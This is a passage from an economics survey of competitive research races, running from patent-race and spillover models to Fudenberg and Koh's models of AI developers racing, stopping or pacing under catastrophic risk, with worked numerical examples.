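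Total spending is too high in both versions. If the two developers in Loury's version chose their spending jointly, each would pay 5 instead of 12. The average wait would lengthen from 2.5 to 3.9 years, but their combined profit would rise from 56 to 62. In Lee and Wilde's version, each would pay 2.3 a year instead of 5.1. A developer that chooses its spending independently overspends because it counts the whole prize as its gain, including the part that comes from lowering its rival's chance of winning.

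Newcomers make the same mistake when they decide whether to enter. If each additional unit of spending buys less than the one before, expected profits in Loury's model stay positive however many developers take part, so another developer always has a reason to enter. If research is more productive above some minimum scale, expected profits fall to zero at a finite number of developers. According to Lee and Wilde's account of Loury's conclusions, that number is larger than is best for society.

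All of this assumes that the prize equals the invention's full value. An inventor usually cannot charge customers everything the invention is worth to them. If the value the inventor cannot collect is large, a pace that wastes the developers' money may still be too slow for everyone else.

### Patents and imitators

Developers in Loury's model choose their spending once and for all. Reinganum's model lets them adjust it during the race, up to a deadline after which they abandon the project. Her developers accumulate knowledge, and each new piece is equally likely to be the one that completes the invention, but learning faster costs disproportionately more.

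With a perfect patent, which leaves the losers with nothing, each developer works harder as the deadline approaches and as the number of rivals grows. In Reinganum's formula, each developer's pace far from the deadline approaches a limit as rivals are added. Each works at two thirds of that limit when there are two developers and at eight ninths when there are five.

Additional rivals speed developers up when the winner keeps the reward, but imitation can reverse this effect. In Reinganum's model, imitators copy the invention at once and at no cost, and the more they earn, the less effort each developer puts into inventing. Developers still make some effort even if imitators earn exactly as much as the inventor, because a developer that waits for a rival may find that the rival never succeeds. In her example where all n developers end up selling the same product in one market, each earns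 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent would have been worth, which is 44 percent with two developers and 11 percent with five. Each developer's effort then falls as the number of developers grows.

### When a small lead ends the race

In these models, no developer can pull ahead, because past work doesn't improve anyone's current chance of success. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied what happens when it does.

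In their simplest model, a developer's hazard rate of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and all developers learn at the same speed. Research loses money at first and makes money later. The patent is valuable enough to make the full research effort profitable for one developer but not for two. If one developer starts a day before the other, the later one drops out immediately.

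The follower drops out on its first day because it can foresee that it would have to quit later. If both firms stayed in, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival still in the race. From then on the leader would never quit, so the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to. Dropping out immediately saves the follower the money it would have spent before that point. It gives up even though discovery depends partly on luck and its own chance of winning might be nearly as good as the leader's. Threatening to stay in regardless would not help, because the leader would not believe the threat. Economists call this preemption.

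A tiny lead can preempt a follower only if the follower cannot overtake, or leapfrog, the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways a follower could leapfrog. One is a lucky breakthrough in a project with several stages. Suppose that a preliminary invention costs 4 a year to pursue and has a hazard rate of 10 percent. Turning it into a patent worth 100 costs another 5 a year, with a hazard rate of 20 percent, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Being in the second stage is then worth 60 to a developer with no rival and 33 to each of two developers competing there.

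While both are in the first stage, the chance of reaching the second is worth 6 a year to each, so both keep paying 4. Once one of them makes the preliminary invention, the other's chance of joining it is worth only 3.3 a year, less than the 4 it pays, so it quits and the leader continues alone. In this example, it doesn't matter who started first.

The other way to leapfrog is to advance unseen during the monitoring lag, the time it takes developers to learn what their rivals have done. Suppose that in each period a developer can take one step at a cost of 5, two steps at a cost of 12, or none. It sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. The first to finish wins 100. A developer with no rival would take one step at a time because that costs less per step.

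If two developers are level with six steps to go, both sprint. Each spends 36 for an even chance of the prize. Together they spend 72, whereas a lone developer would spend 30 and take twice as long. A developer that falls two steps behind gives up. If it is only one step behind, the outcome is uncertain. When the leader needs one more step, the follower gives up 86 percent of the time and otherwise sprints, hoping that the leader has taken only one step. The leader guards against this by sprinting 76 percent of the time.

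A larger prize keeps tied developers working at full effort for longer and makes a follower one step behind more likely to compete, but a follower two steps behind still does not. A shorter monitoring lag has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if developers learn of each other's moves twice as fast, the largest gap at which a follower still competes halves, and with no lag any lead is decisive. Visibility helped two developers pause together in the stag hunt of the first section, but here it ends the race by making one of them drop out.

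Once its rival drops out, the remaining developer has no reason to hurry. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how much each developer values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A race between unequal developers may therefore be much less wasteful than the Tullock contest suggests.

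This result is weaker under uncertainty. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader still works harder than the follower, but both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage race, where both developers speed up when the follower catches up. In the laboratory patent races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was also highest when players were level.

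The threat of preemption also makes developers give up sensible delays. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* starts from the fact that waiting has value when an investment is uncertain and irreversible. Suppose a project costs 60 and is equally likely to be worth 120 or 20. Investing now yields an average profit of 10. Waiting a year to learn the project's value, and investing only if it is 120, yields an average of about 29 at a discount rate of 5 percent. But if there is more than a 65 percent chance that a rival takes the project during that year, the developer does better to invest now.

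### When research leaks

Research that rivals can use has the opposite problem, because every improvement a developer makes also strengthens its competitors. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) studied two companies that choose their research jointly but remain rivals in the market, as companies do when they pool basic research and then sell competing products.

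In the model, each developer first pays for research that lowers its production cost, and then both decide how much to sell. The spillover rate β, between 0 and 1, is the share of each cost reduction that the rival gets for free. The table shows an example in which the price is 130 minus total output, production initially costs 60 a unit, and a developer pays x² to cut its own unit cost by x.

| Spillover rate | Cost cut when each chooses alone | Cost cut when they choose jointly | Price when each chooses alone | Price when they choose jointly |
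|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.75 | 70 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 70 | 46 |

With no spillover, a cost reduction lets one developer take sales from the other. Developers who choose their research jointly take this loss into account and do less than half as much as they would separately. With a full spillover, a developer acting alone stops early because its rival would get the same cost reduction without paying. Developers who choose jointly don't have this concern and do almost three times as much research. The two effects cancel at a spillover rate of one half.

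An erratum by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected a reversed inequality that had obscured the result for small spillovers, where developers that compete in everything do more research and produce more than those that choose their research jointly. In the top row, choosing jointly means less research and raises each developer's profit from 500 to 612.5. But their customers pay 7.5 more per unit and lose more than the developers gain. Rivals in this row therefore go too fast only in terms of their own profits. A research agreement between them would slow down a useful technology, whereas the same agreement in the bottom row would help everyone.

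### Waiting for somebody else's trial

Developers may also hold back because they don't know whether a technology will work and hope that somebody else will find out. Economists study this with bandit models, named after slot machines, in which each developer divides its time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may or may not be better. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) describes information as a public good in this setting, because everyone sees everyone's results and each developer is tempted to free ride on the others' experiments.

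Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solve a version with simple formulas. Their examples are health authorities that could try a new drug on some of their patients and oil companies that could drill at an unexplored site. If the risky option is bad, it never succeeds. If it is good, it succeeds at random moments, and the first success proves to everyone that it works. Until then, each failed trial makes everyone more pessimistic.

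Let s be the payoff per year from the safe option, g the average yearly payoff from a good risky one, and μ the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. A group of N developers that maximises its joint payoff continues the trials until its confidence that the option is good falls to

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

Suppose s is 1 and g is 2, and the discount rate and the success rate are both 10 percent a year, so μ is 1. At the start, everyone thinks the new option has an even chance of being good. A lone developer gives up when its confidence falls to one third, after 6.9 years without success. Ten developers acting as a group would continue until their confidence fell to one twelfth. That takes 24 years of trials in total but only 2.4 calendar years, because all ten work at once.

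Ten developers acting independently carry out only 6.9 years of trials in total, the same as one developer alone. Each gains as much from a rival's trial as from its own, so as confidence in the new option drops, they all leave the trials to others. If the option is good, they miss it half the time, while the cooperating group misses it one time in eleven.

The trials also go more slowly. When confidence has fallen to 40 percent, a lone developer would still work on the trial full-time. In the equilibrium where all developers behave alike, two developers together put in 27 percent of one developer's time, and ten together put in 15 percent. Adding developers reduces total effort at this point, whereas it left total effort unchanged in the shared-research example at the start.

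Keller and colleagues find that taking turns helps. In some equilibria, one developer runs the trials while another waits, and then they swap. If the number of turns is finite, whoever takes the last one stops where a lone developer would. The total amount of research is therefore no larger than a lone developer's, although it gets done faster if the developers share the work more evenly. If the turns become shorter and shorter without ever reaching a last one, the total can come close to the best amount, but the research still goes too slowly. Each developer does its part because the others won't start theirs until its failures have lowered everyone's confidence far enough.

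What Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect works against free riding. A developer may run more trials today because good results would persuade others to run their own, and it would learn from those. The effect arises in their model because information arrives gradually, so there is always more to learn. It disappears in Keller and colleagues' model, where one success fully answers the question, so the pioneer learns nothing from later trials by others. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds a stronger effect when developers build on one another's discoveries. Shared knowledge then accumulates faster, and the prospect of better innovations makes exploring more worthwhile, which can offset much of the free riding.

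How severe free riding looks also depends on which strategies the model allows. Bolton and Harris, and Keller and colleagues, consider only Markov strategies, which cannot punish a developer for past free riding. Hörner and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, drop this restriction and find that fully efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs include continuous random noise. The free riding in this case comes from the restriction on strategies. But other outcomes remain possible, so developers would still have to settle on an efficient equilibrium.

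### What decides which force wins

Most research offers both a private prize and a shared benefit, so the two examples from the start of the section can apply together. Suppose developers compete for a prize of 100, with each one's expected share proportional to its effort, and each also gains 2√X, where X is the total effort.

| Developers | Total effort they choose | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|
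| 2 | 58 | 4 |
| 5 | 89 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 105 | 400 |

Two developers put in over fourteen times as much effort as they should, ten put in exactly the right amount, and twenty put in about a quarter of what they should. Total effort to win the prize stays fairly similar as the number of developers grows, while the shared benefit becomes more valuable with each developer that can use it. Adding developers can therefore turn a race that is too fast into one that is too slow, although in a pure patent race it only increases the excess speed.

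The size of the prize matters just as much. With ten developers, a prize of 10 produces a total effort of only 12.5, and a prize of 400 produces 380. The best total is 100 in both cases. In this example, the two errors cancel when the prize equals the square of the number of developers. A patent that enlarges the prize corrects free riding up to that point and causes waste beyond it.

The best amount of research also depends on whose benefits are counted. If people outside the race gain as much from the research as the ten developers do together, the best total rises from 100 to 400, so developers who settle on the best amount for themselves do only a quarter of what would be best for everyone.

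## When developers can only stop for good

In a patent race, a developer drops out when it expects to lose. A developer that is winning may also have reason to stop if further progress on the technology could destroy everyone's business. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two developers take such a technology when neither can resume after stopping.

Both developers start at the same level of technology and advance at the same fixed speed, so a developer's level equals the time it has spent in the race. Its profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either developer is advancing, a disaster may strike at a hazard rate that depends on the frontier, the higher of the two levels. It is as if a disaster would occur when the leader reached some unknown level. After a disaster, neither developer earns anything again. Once both have stopped, the danger ends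 and they keep earning from what they have already built.

### The ceiling and the floor

Once a developer's rival has stopped, advancing a little further raises all of the developer's later profit by some percentage but also puts all of that profit at risk. The developer therefore continues while the percentage growth in its profit exceeds the hazard rate, and stops when it no longer does. Its patience doesn't affect when it stops, because greater patience raises the value of the extra profit and of the profit at risk by the same proportion.

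In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer at level x with a rival at level y earns a profit proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is a prize that grows with the developer's own technology. The second is the developer's market share, and γ measures how strongly that share responds to a lead. The hazard rate at level t is λ₀e^(κt). Here β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, with time measured in years.

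When the two developers are level, each has half the market. If one advances while the other stands still, its share initially grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and its prize at 0.3, so its profit grows at 0.8. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4t) equals 4, which happens after 2.5 × ln 4, or 3.47 years. This is the ceiling, the earliest time a developer would stop if it assumed its rival was standing still.

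Now suppose the rival never advances from its starting point. The developer already has most of the market, so its share grows more slowly, at a rate of 1/(e^t + 1). It stops when 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) equals 0.2e^(0.4t), which happens at 1.91 years, when both sides are about 0.43. This time is the floor, and Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a monopolist's stopping point.

If developers immediately see when another stops, every subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the frontier at least to the floor and no further than the ceiling. The argument for the ceiling works backwards from a developer left alone there, which stops immediately. If two developers are still advancing at the ceiling, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Continuing cannot be better, since it would not benefit a developer even if its rival stood still, and it is worse if the rival keeps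 advancing. With more than two developers, the same reasoning applies to each stop in turn.

The floor depends on the developer that stops last. That developer has at least as much reason to continue as one whose rival never started, because in the model a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a developer's own progress raises its profit.

The table also shows when the two developers would stop if they could commit to a common date. When they advance together, their market shares stay the same and profit grows only with the prize, at 0.3 a year, so they would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3.

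| Stopping point | Years | Hazard rate | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common date for the pair | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

Even the floor is well past the best common date, because the "monopolist" still gains market share from the rival that has stopped. If one developer stopped after 1.01 years, the other would continue to about 2.3 years and take 79 percent of the market. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the two never stop together before the ceiling, since each would gain by letting the other stop and then going a little further. They either stop at different times, both before the ceiling, or stop together at the ceiling. With these numbers and a discount rate of 10 percent, both still stop at the ceiling in the equilibrium where one developer has the role of stopping first. Even with perfect visibility, the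 race therefore ends only after a disaster has become more likely than not.

Competition for market share causes all of the delay beyond 1.01 years. If γ were 0, each developer would always have half the market, and the ceiling and the floor would both fall to 1.01 years. More danger makes developers stop earlier, in this example by enough to lower the chance of disaster. If λ₀ doubled to 0.4, the ceiling would drop to 1.73 years and the chance of disaster by then would be 63 percent instead of 78.

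This deterrent depends on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous after development ends. A developer then compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is the speed at which it rises and r is the discount rate. If the hazard rate grows at a proportional rate of 0.4 a year, this fraction never exceeds 0.4. Profit still grows at 0.8 for a developer level with its rival, so the ceiling disappears. A severe but constant danger would not restrain anyone, because developers would face it whether or not they stopped.

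### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling also depends on each developer seeing immediately when the other stops. To isolate the effect of a monitoring lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which the ceiling is at zero, so without a lag both developers would stop immediately. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25 a year, the hazard rate is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 0.1.

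Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each developer, and racing forever is worth 1.18 times. A developer that stops while its rival never does gets only 0.74 times, because it falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. If the rival notices the stop after a random delay, stopping first is worth between 0.74 and 10 times current yearly profit.

Once the average detection delay exceeds 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist. Disaster arrives after one year on average, so with a 15-year delay the rival would notice in time only about 6 percent of the time. Even that chance is enough to make stopping first as good as racing, so slow detection alone is a weak obstacle to stopping in this example. It is a stronger obstacle if developers are impatient. At a discount rate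 of 0.5, a delay of three years is enough to support endless racing.

With faster detection, every equilibrium eventually ends the race, but each developer would like the other to stop first. The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. A developer that holds out gains only the ground it covers before its rival's stop becomes known, while every extra month of joint racing endangers both. If stops are detected quickly, neither waits long, and the average overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that lags also cause problems for reversible slowdowns when capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

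### Doubting whether the rival will ever stop

So far, each developer has been certain that its rival will respond rationally if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever it learns. A rational developer can then help end the race in two ways, each of which requires it to be confident enough that its rival is also rational.

Rational developers can all stop on the same date without waiting for confirmation that the others have stopped. But each has a reason to keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped, because this protects it against a rival that never does. The sooner a developer would learn of a rival's stop, the less it loses by waiting, so stopping together requires more confidence that the rival will stop too.

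Alternatively, one developer can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes this safer because a rational rival follows sooner, so a developer can stop first with less confidence that its rival is rational. The table shows both requirements in the same example, with a discount rate of 0.1. The last column assumes each developer is 8.3 percent confident that its rival is rational.

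| Average delay | Confidence needed to stop together | Confidence needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Both stop at once, or neither ever does |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Neither ever stops |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One can stop first and the other follow |

Better monitoring can prevent early stopping, although further improvement restores it. Shortening the delay from three years to one removes the equilibrium in which both developers stop immediately, because each would now rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. At this level of trust, neither will stop first, so two rational developers race until a disaster occurs. Shortening the delay to six months makes stopping first worthwhile.

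Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, no developer stops in any equilibrium. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. When trust is high, endless racing by two rational developers becomes less likely as trust increases. Its probability is at most the square of the ratio of the odds of rationality needed to stop first to the odds that developers actually assign. In the bottom row this limit is still 90 percent, so the restored cooperation is far from secure.

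These confidence levels are low because racing is extremely dangerous in the example. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, a developer with a one-year delay would need 58 percent confidence to stop together and 25 percent to stop first. The amount of monitoring and trust a joint stop requires therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the developers think the technology is.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

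In *Racing to Ruin*, developers learn nothing about safety by waiting. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, study a race in which waiting does improve safety knowledge, and the danger comes from deploying a technology before understanding it.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and, in every period, a fixed chance of reaching the next. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, where e is enmity and is less than 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

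Two states that are level at the second stage can both wait for the third. Each then has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2. Suppose enmity, e, is 0.5 and an attempt with the weaker version would settle the race, by victory or by disaster, 40 percent of the time. Deploying it avoids an expected loss of 0.25 in those cases, for an average benefit of 0.1. Waiting is better if the attempt has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Neither state has to trust the other to give up the technology, since both still hope to win it safely.

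A state that is behind has less to gain from waiting, because its rival will probably master the technology first. If enmity is high and its cruder version has a decent chance of working, the state deploys it despite the danger. Catching up would let it build something equally powerful with less risk, so a level race can be safer than one with a moderate gap. In the Armstrong model, a larger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that a gap makes the race safer if enmity is modest or the trailing state is too far behind to have much chance of success.

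A small improvement in the technology's safety can raise the overall risk of disaster, because states may then deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. In an example where enmity is 0.3, states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if an attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17 percent, the laggard waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and both use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a higher hazard rate lowered the overall chance of disaster.

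When several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues examine the one with the lowest risk, but they acknowledge that real states may fail to reach it. For some intermediate incentives, each state holds back only if it expects the other to do so. Their results therefore show when restraint is possible, but not whether it will happen.

### When the rival is sure to go ahead

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in 2025, revised in 2026) also assumes that time spent on research makes the technology safer. Tan bases his claim that a larger disaster deters nobody on a comparison of two payoffs.

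Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, D the harm from disaster and p the chance that the technology is safe. If the winner takes everything, the first developer to deploy expects pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − p)D. The difference is pV − I, which does not depend on D. If V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and p is 0.5, the first developer expects −60 and the other expects −100. A developer therefore accepts an expected loss to avoid a larger one, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

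In Tan's model, developers deploy once V exceeds I/p (20 here), although deployment is profitable only when V exceeds 220. The size of the disaster, D, matters only if a developer thinks itself safer than its rival, in which case a larger disaster makes going first more attractive. If the developer put its own chance of safety at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the advantage of going first would rise from 40 to 60. Doubling D would then raise it to 80.

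The three models differ most in what happens when one developer holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rational rival sees the stop and stops too. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the rival may also prefer to wait and learn. Tan compares going first only with coming second, so a developer that waits always sees its rival deploy. He defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default.

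This is the weakest assumption of the three, because it leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where he gives waiting a value of 0 and a larger disaster does deter a first strike. His formula for the standoff is the same as his formula for profitable deployment when the winner takes everything, so the two cases differ only in what he assumes the rival will do.

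Suppose that in the race, too, each developer gets 0 if both wait, and that if both deploy at once, each has an even chance of being first. With the numbers above, the game is a stag hunt. A developer does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is at least 25 percent likely to wait. A larger disaster makes restraint easier in this version, since the required probability falls to 11 percent if D doubles to 400.

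Tan's conclusion can still hold over time, but for a reason that is not part of his comparison of payoffs. Suppose that p rises smoothly and visibly for both developers until the technology is almost perfectly safe. If D is 200, going first becomes profitable when p passes 0.7. If one developer plans to deploy then, the other does better to deploy a moment earlier, when the technology is almost as safe. The first can foresee this and go earlier still. As in a preemption race, the planned deployment keeps moving earlier until p is only 0.1, where going first is no better than coming second. Each developer then expects −180. If both had waited until the technology was almost perfectly safe, each could have expected about 45, ignoring any losses from delay.

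This unravelling needs a foreseeable date at which deployment becomes profitable. Suppose that research can never raise p above 0.9. Whether the developers race then depends on the size of the disaster, D. If D is 200, such a date exists and the developers rush. If D is 2,000, deployment is profitable only when p is above 0.957, so the date never comes and both can wait indefinitely. Sudden breakthroughs can also prevent the unravelling, because there may be no moment when the technology is almost safe and a developer could deploy just before its rival. This is why the states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait.

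Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race to artificial general intelligence, because the winner would still take everything. This does not follow if a disaster changes what developers believe about safety, because his threshold, I/p, rises as p falls. In the example, an accident that lowered both developers' estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.3 would not change their decisions, since the threshold would rise only to 33. An accident that lowered the estimate below 0.1 would push the threshold above 100, and neither developer would want to go first.

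## When developers can slow down and resume

A developer that stops for good gives up all later progress. If it can resume, it risks only the progress it misses while it waits, so slowing down is much less risky. Fudenberg and Koh study this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two developers can change their speed at any moment. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called on AI developers to pace frontier development, and asked when profit-seeking developers would do so without government intervention.

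### Speed, safety and profit

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, and determines the highest level of capability that is harmless. Pacing means keeping the frontier at that level. If the frontier moves beyond it, a disaster can permanently end both developers' profits, and the hazard rate never falls as the frontier moves further past that level.

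Because the danger comes from existing capability, developers that have passed the threshold remain in danger during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate r is 3 and g is 0.5. Profit then grows at a rate of 1 if both developers race and 0.5 if both pace. If only one races, its profit grows at 1.5 and its rival's doesn't grow at all. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, an r of 3 means a discount rate of 30 percent a year.

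### What leaders and followers do

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a developer always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy, in which its speed depends on its position in the race.

| Position | Behaviour under the pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Level, below the threshold | Both race until they reach it |
| Level, on the threshold | Both advance at speed g |
| Level, slightly above the threshold | Both pause until safety catches up, then advance at speed g |
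| Level, far above the threshold | Both race forever |
| One ahead | The follower races, and the leader does whatever pays best against a racing follower |

The follower can race without adding to the hazard, which depends only on the frontier. The leader may wait for the follower immediately, race to some distance above the threshold and wait there, or never wait. If it waits, the follower catches up and the two then move at the same speed.

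Developers that are level but already beyond the threshold wait only if safety will arrive soon. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, they wait if safety will take less than 0.12 units of time to arrive, and otherwise race forever. A much higher hazard rate doesn't make them much more patient, because it also makes waiting more dangerous. No constant hazard rate in this example would make them wait longer than about 0.34 units. The pacing strategy therefore works best for developers that adopt it before safety knowledge has fallen far behind.

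### Three regions of danger

The set of equilibrium strategies depends on how dangerous a race would be. Payoffs are multiples of the profit a developer currently earns per unit of time. Suppose both developers are on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profit grows at g(α − β), so each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4 in the example. If they race forever at a constant hazard rate λ, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

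The hazard rate may rise during the race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing rate. It is an average of the hazard rates during the race, with each moment weighted by the discounted profit a developer expects to earn then. In the example, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 6.41 for each unit of distance above the threshold. After one unit of time, racers face a hazard rate of 3.2. The effective hazard is only 0.9 because developers expect to earn most of the discounted profit earlier, when the hazard rate is lower.

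The lower cutoff for the effective hazard is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both developers get from racing. At or above this cutoff, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing. Below it, pacing cannot last, because a developer that switches to racing gets at least the joint racing payoff, since the worst its rival can do is race too. Both developers prefer joint racing in this region, as in the game of deadlock.

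The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader is on the threshold and its rival always races. Racing instead of pacing raises the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α. The gain is larger than in the previous comparison because the rival races either way, so the leader's choice doesn't affect how fast the rival takes business from it. Racing is the leader's best response if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

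| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each developer's progress hurts the other. Without business stealing, a developer's private gain from racing would equal the pair's joint gain, and the two cutoffs would be the same.

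These are Markov-perfect equilibria, so the strategies must be best responses even from unequal positions. Racing is not an equilibrium above the upper cutoff because a developer that is ahead would gain by slowing to the safe pace until its rival caught up. A developer exactly level with a racing rival would not gain by slowing, since the rival would immediately take over the frontier and the danger would remain. The theorem covers only these two strategies, so it doesn't rule out other equilibria at high risk.

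### When a leader should wait

At an effective hazard of 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader on the threshold has a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to the safe pace, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower will keep racing, slowing down until then is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the follower will pace once it draws level, slowing down is worth 0.370, so the leader slows down.

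The leader would lose 1.5 percent by wrongly trusting its rival and gain 7 percent by rightly trusting it. It should therefore wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to pace, a much lower threshold than the 55 percent required in the first section's stag hunt. Slowing down is worth the risk here because it is brief and the leader can resume racing as soon as the rival fails to cooperate.

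Waiting is a worse bet for a developer with a larger lead, because it has to wait longer and give up more. With a lead of 0.2, the leader needs to be 48 percent confident that its rival will pace. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.9, a leader more than 0.29 ahead won't wait even for a rival that is certain to pace. Such a leader earns at least 2.4 times as much as its rival. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the winner more careful, because a developer gains nothing from a wider margin of victory.

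Developers that are already level have a simpler choice. If one of them breaks the joint pace, the other sees this and immediately starts racing too. The first developer never builds a lead, so it gets the joint racing payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.4.

### Faster safety and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because developers then gain less by moving faster than it does. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 wherever the frontier is above the threshold, and α and β are as in the example. Of the two equilibria, only racing exists if g is below 0.1, both exist if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing exists if g is above 0.55.

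If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racers pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, so faster safety progress never favours racing. But it may not eliminate racing. In the example, if the hazard rate rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

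Patience affects the cutoffs only when the hazard rises during the race. A patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race, so its effective hazard is higher. In the example with a rising hazard, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising the discount rate to 8 lowers the effective hazard to 0.41, and pacing is no longer possible.

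### The threat of a race

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that require developers to remember who cheated, unlike the two strategies above. Under a grim trigger, both developers pace until one deviates, and then both race forever.

They show that this threat is credible if the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then a best response to a racing rival. Permanent pacing is possible if and only if each developer gets at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing at every level of capability they will pass through. No other punishment would make permanent pacing possible in more cases, because a developer can always secure the joint racing payoff by racing. With the profit formula used so far, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so memory doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of risk.

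The condition must hold for both developers. Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.9 and one developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 3 instead of 2. Joint pacing is worth 0.5 to that developer and joint racing is worth 0.526, so it would race. The other developer cannot deter it by threatening to race, because it prefers joint racing to joint pacing.

Memory also makes less cautious forms of cooperation possible. In the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, the developers can take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both can earn more than they would by pacing. Even the first turn takes the frontier above the threshold, so they accept some risk of disaster in return for periods of high profit. The best equilibrium for the developers may therefore not be the safest one, although the developers in the example are too impatient to take turns.

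Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of disaster is still limited in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if r is greater than α and g is greater than one half. A developer can always pause on its own, and its rival then has a selfish reason to let safety catch up, since a disaster would end the rival's profits too. This guarantees each developer a minimum payoff, which an equilibrium with too high a chance of disaster could not provide. They also prove that when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and developers discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a level start on the threshold is a permanent race. If α is 2 and β is 1, "heavily enough" means that the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5.

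### Hidden progress

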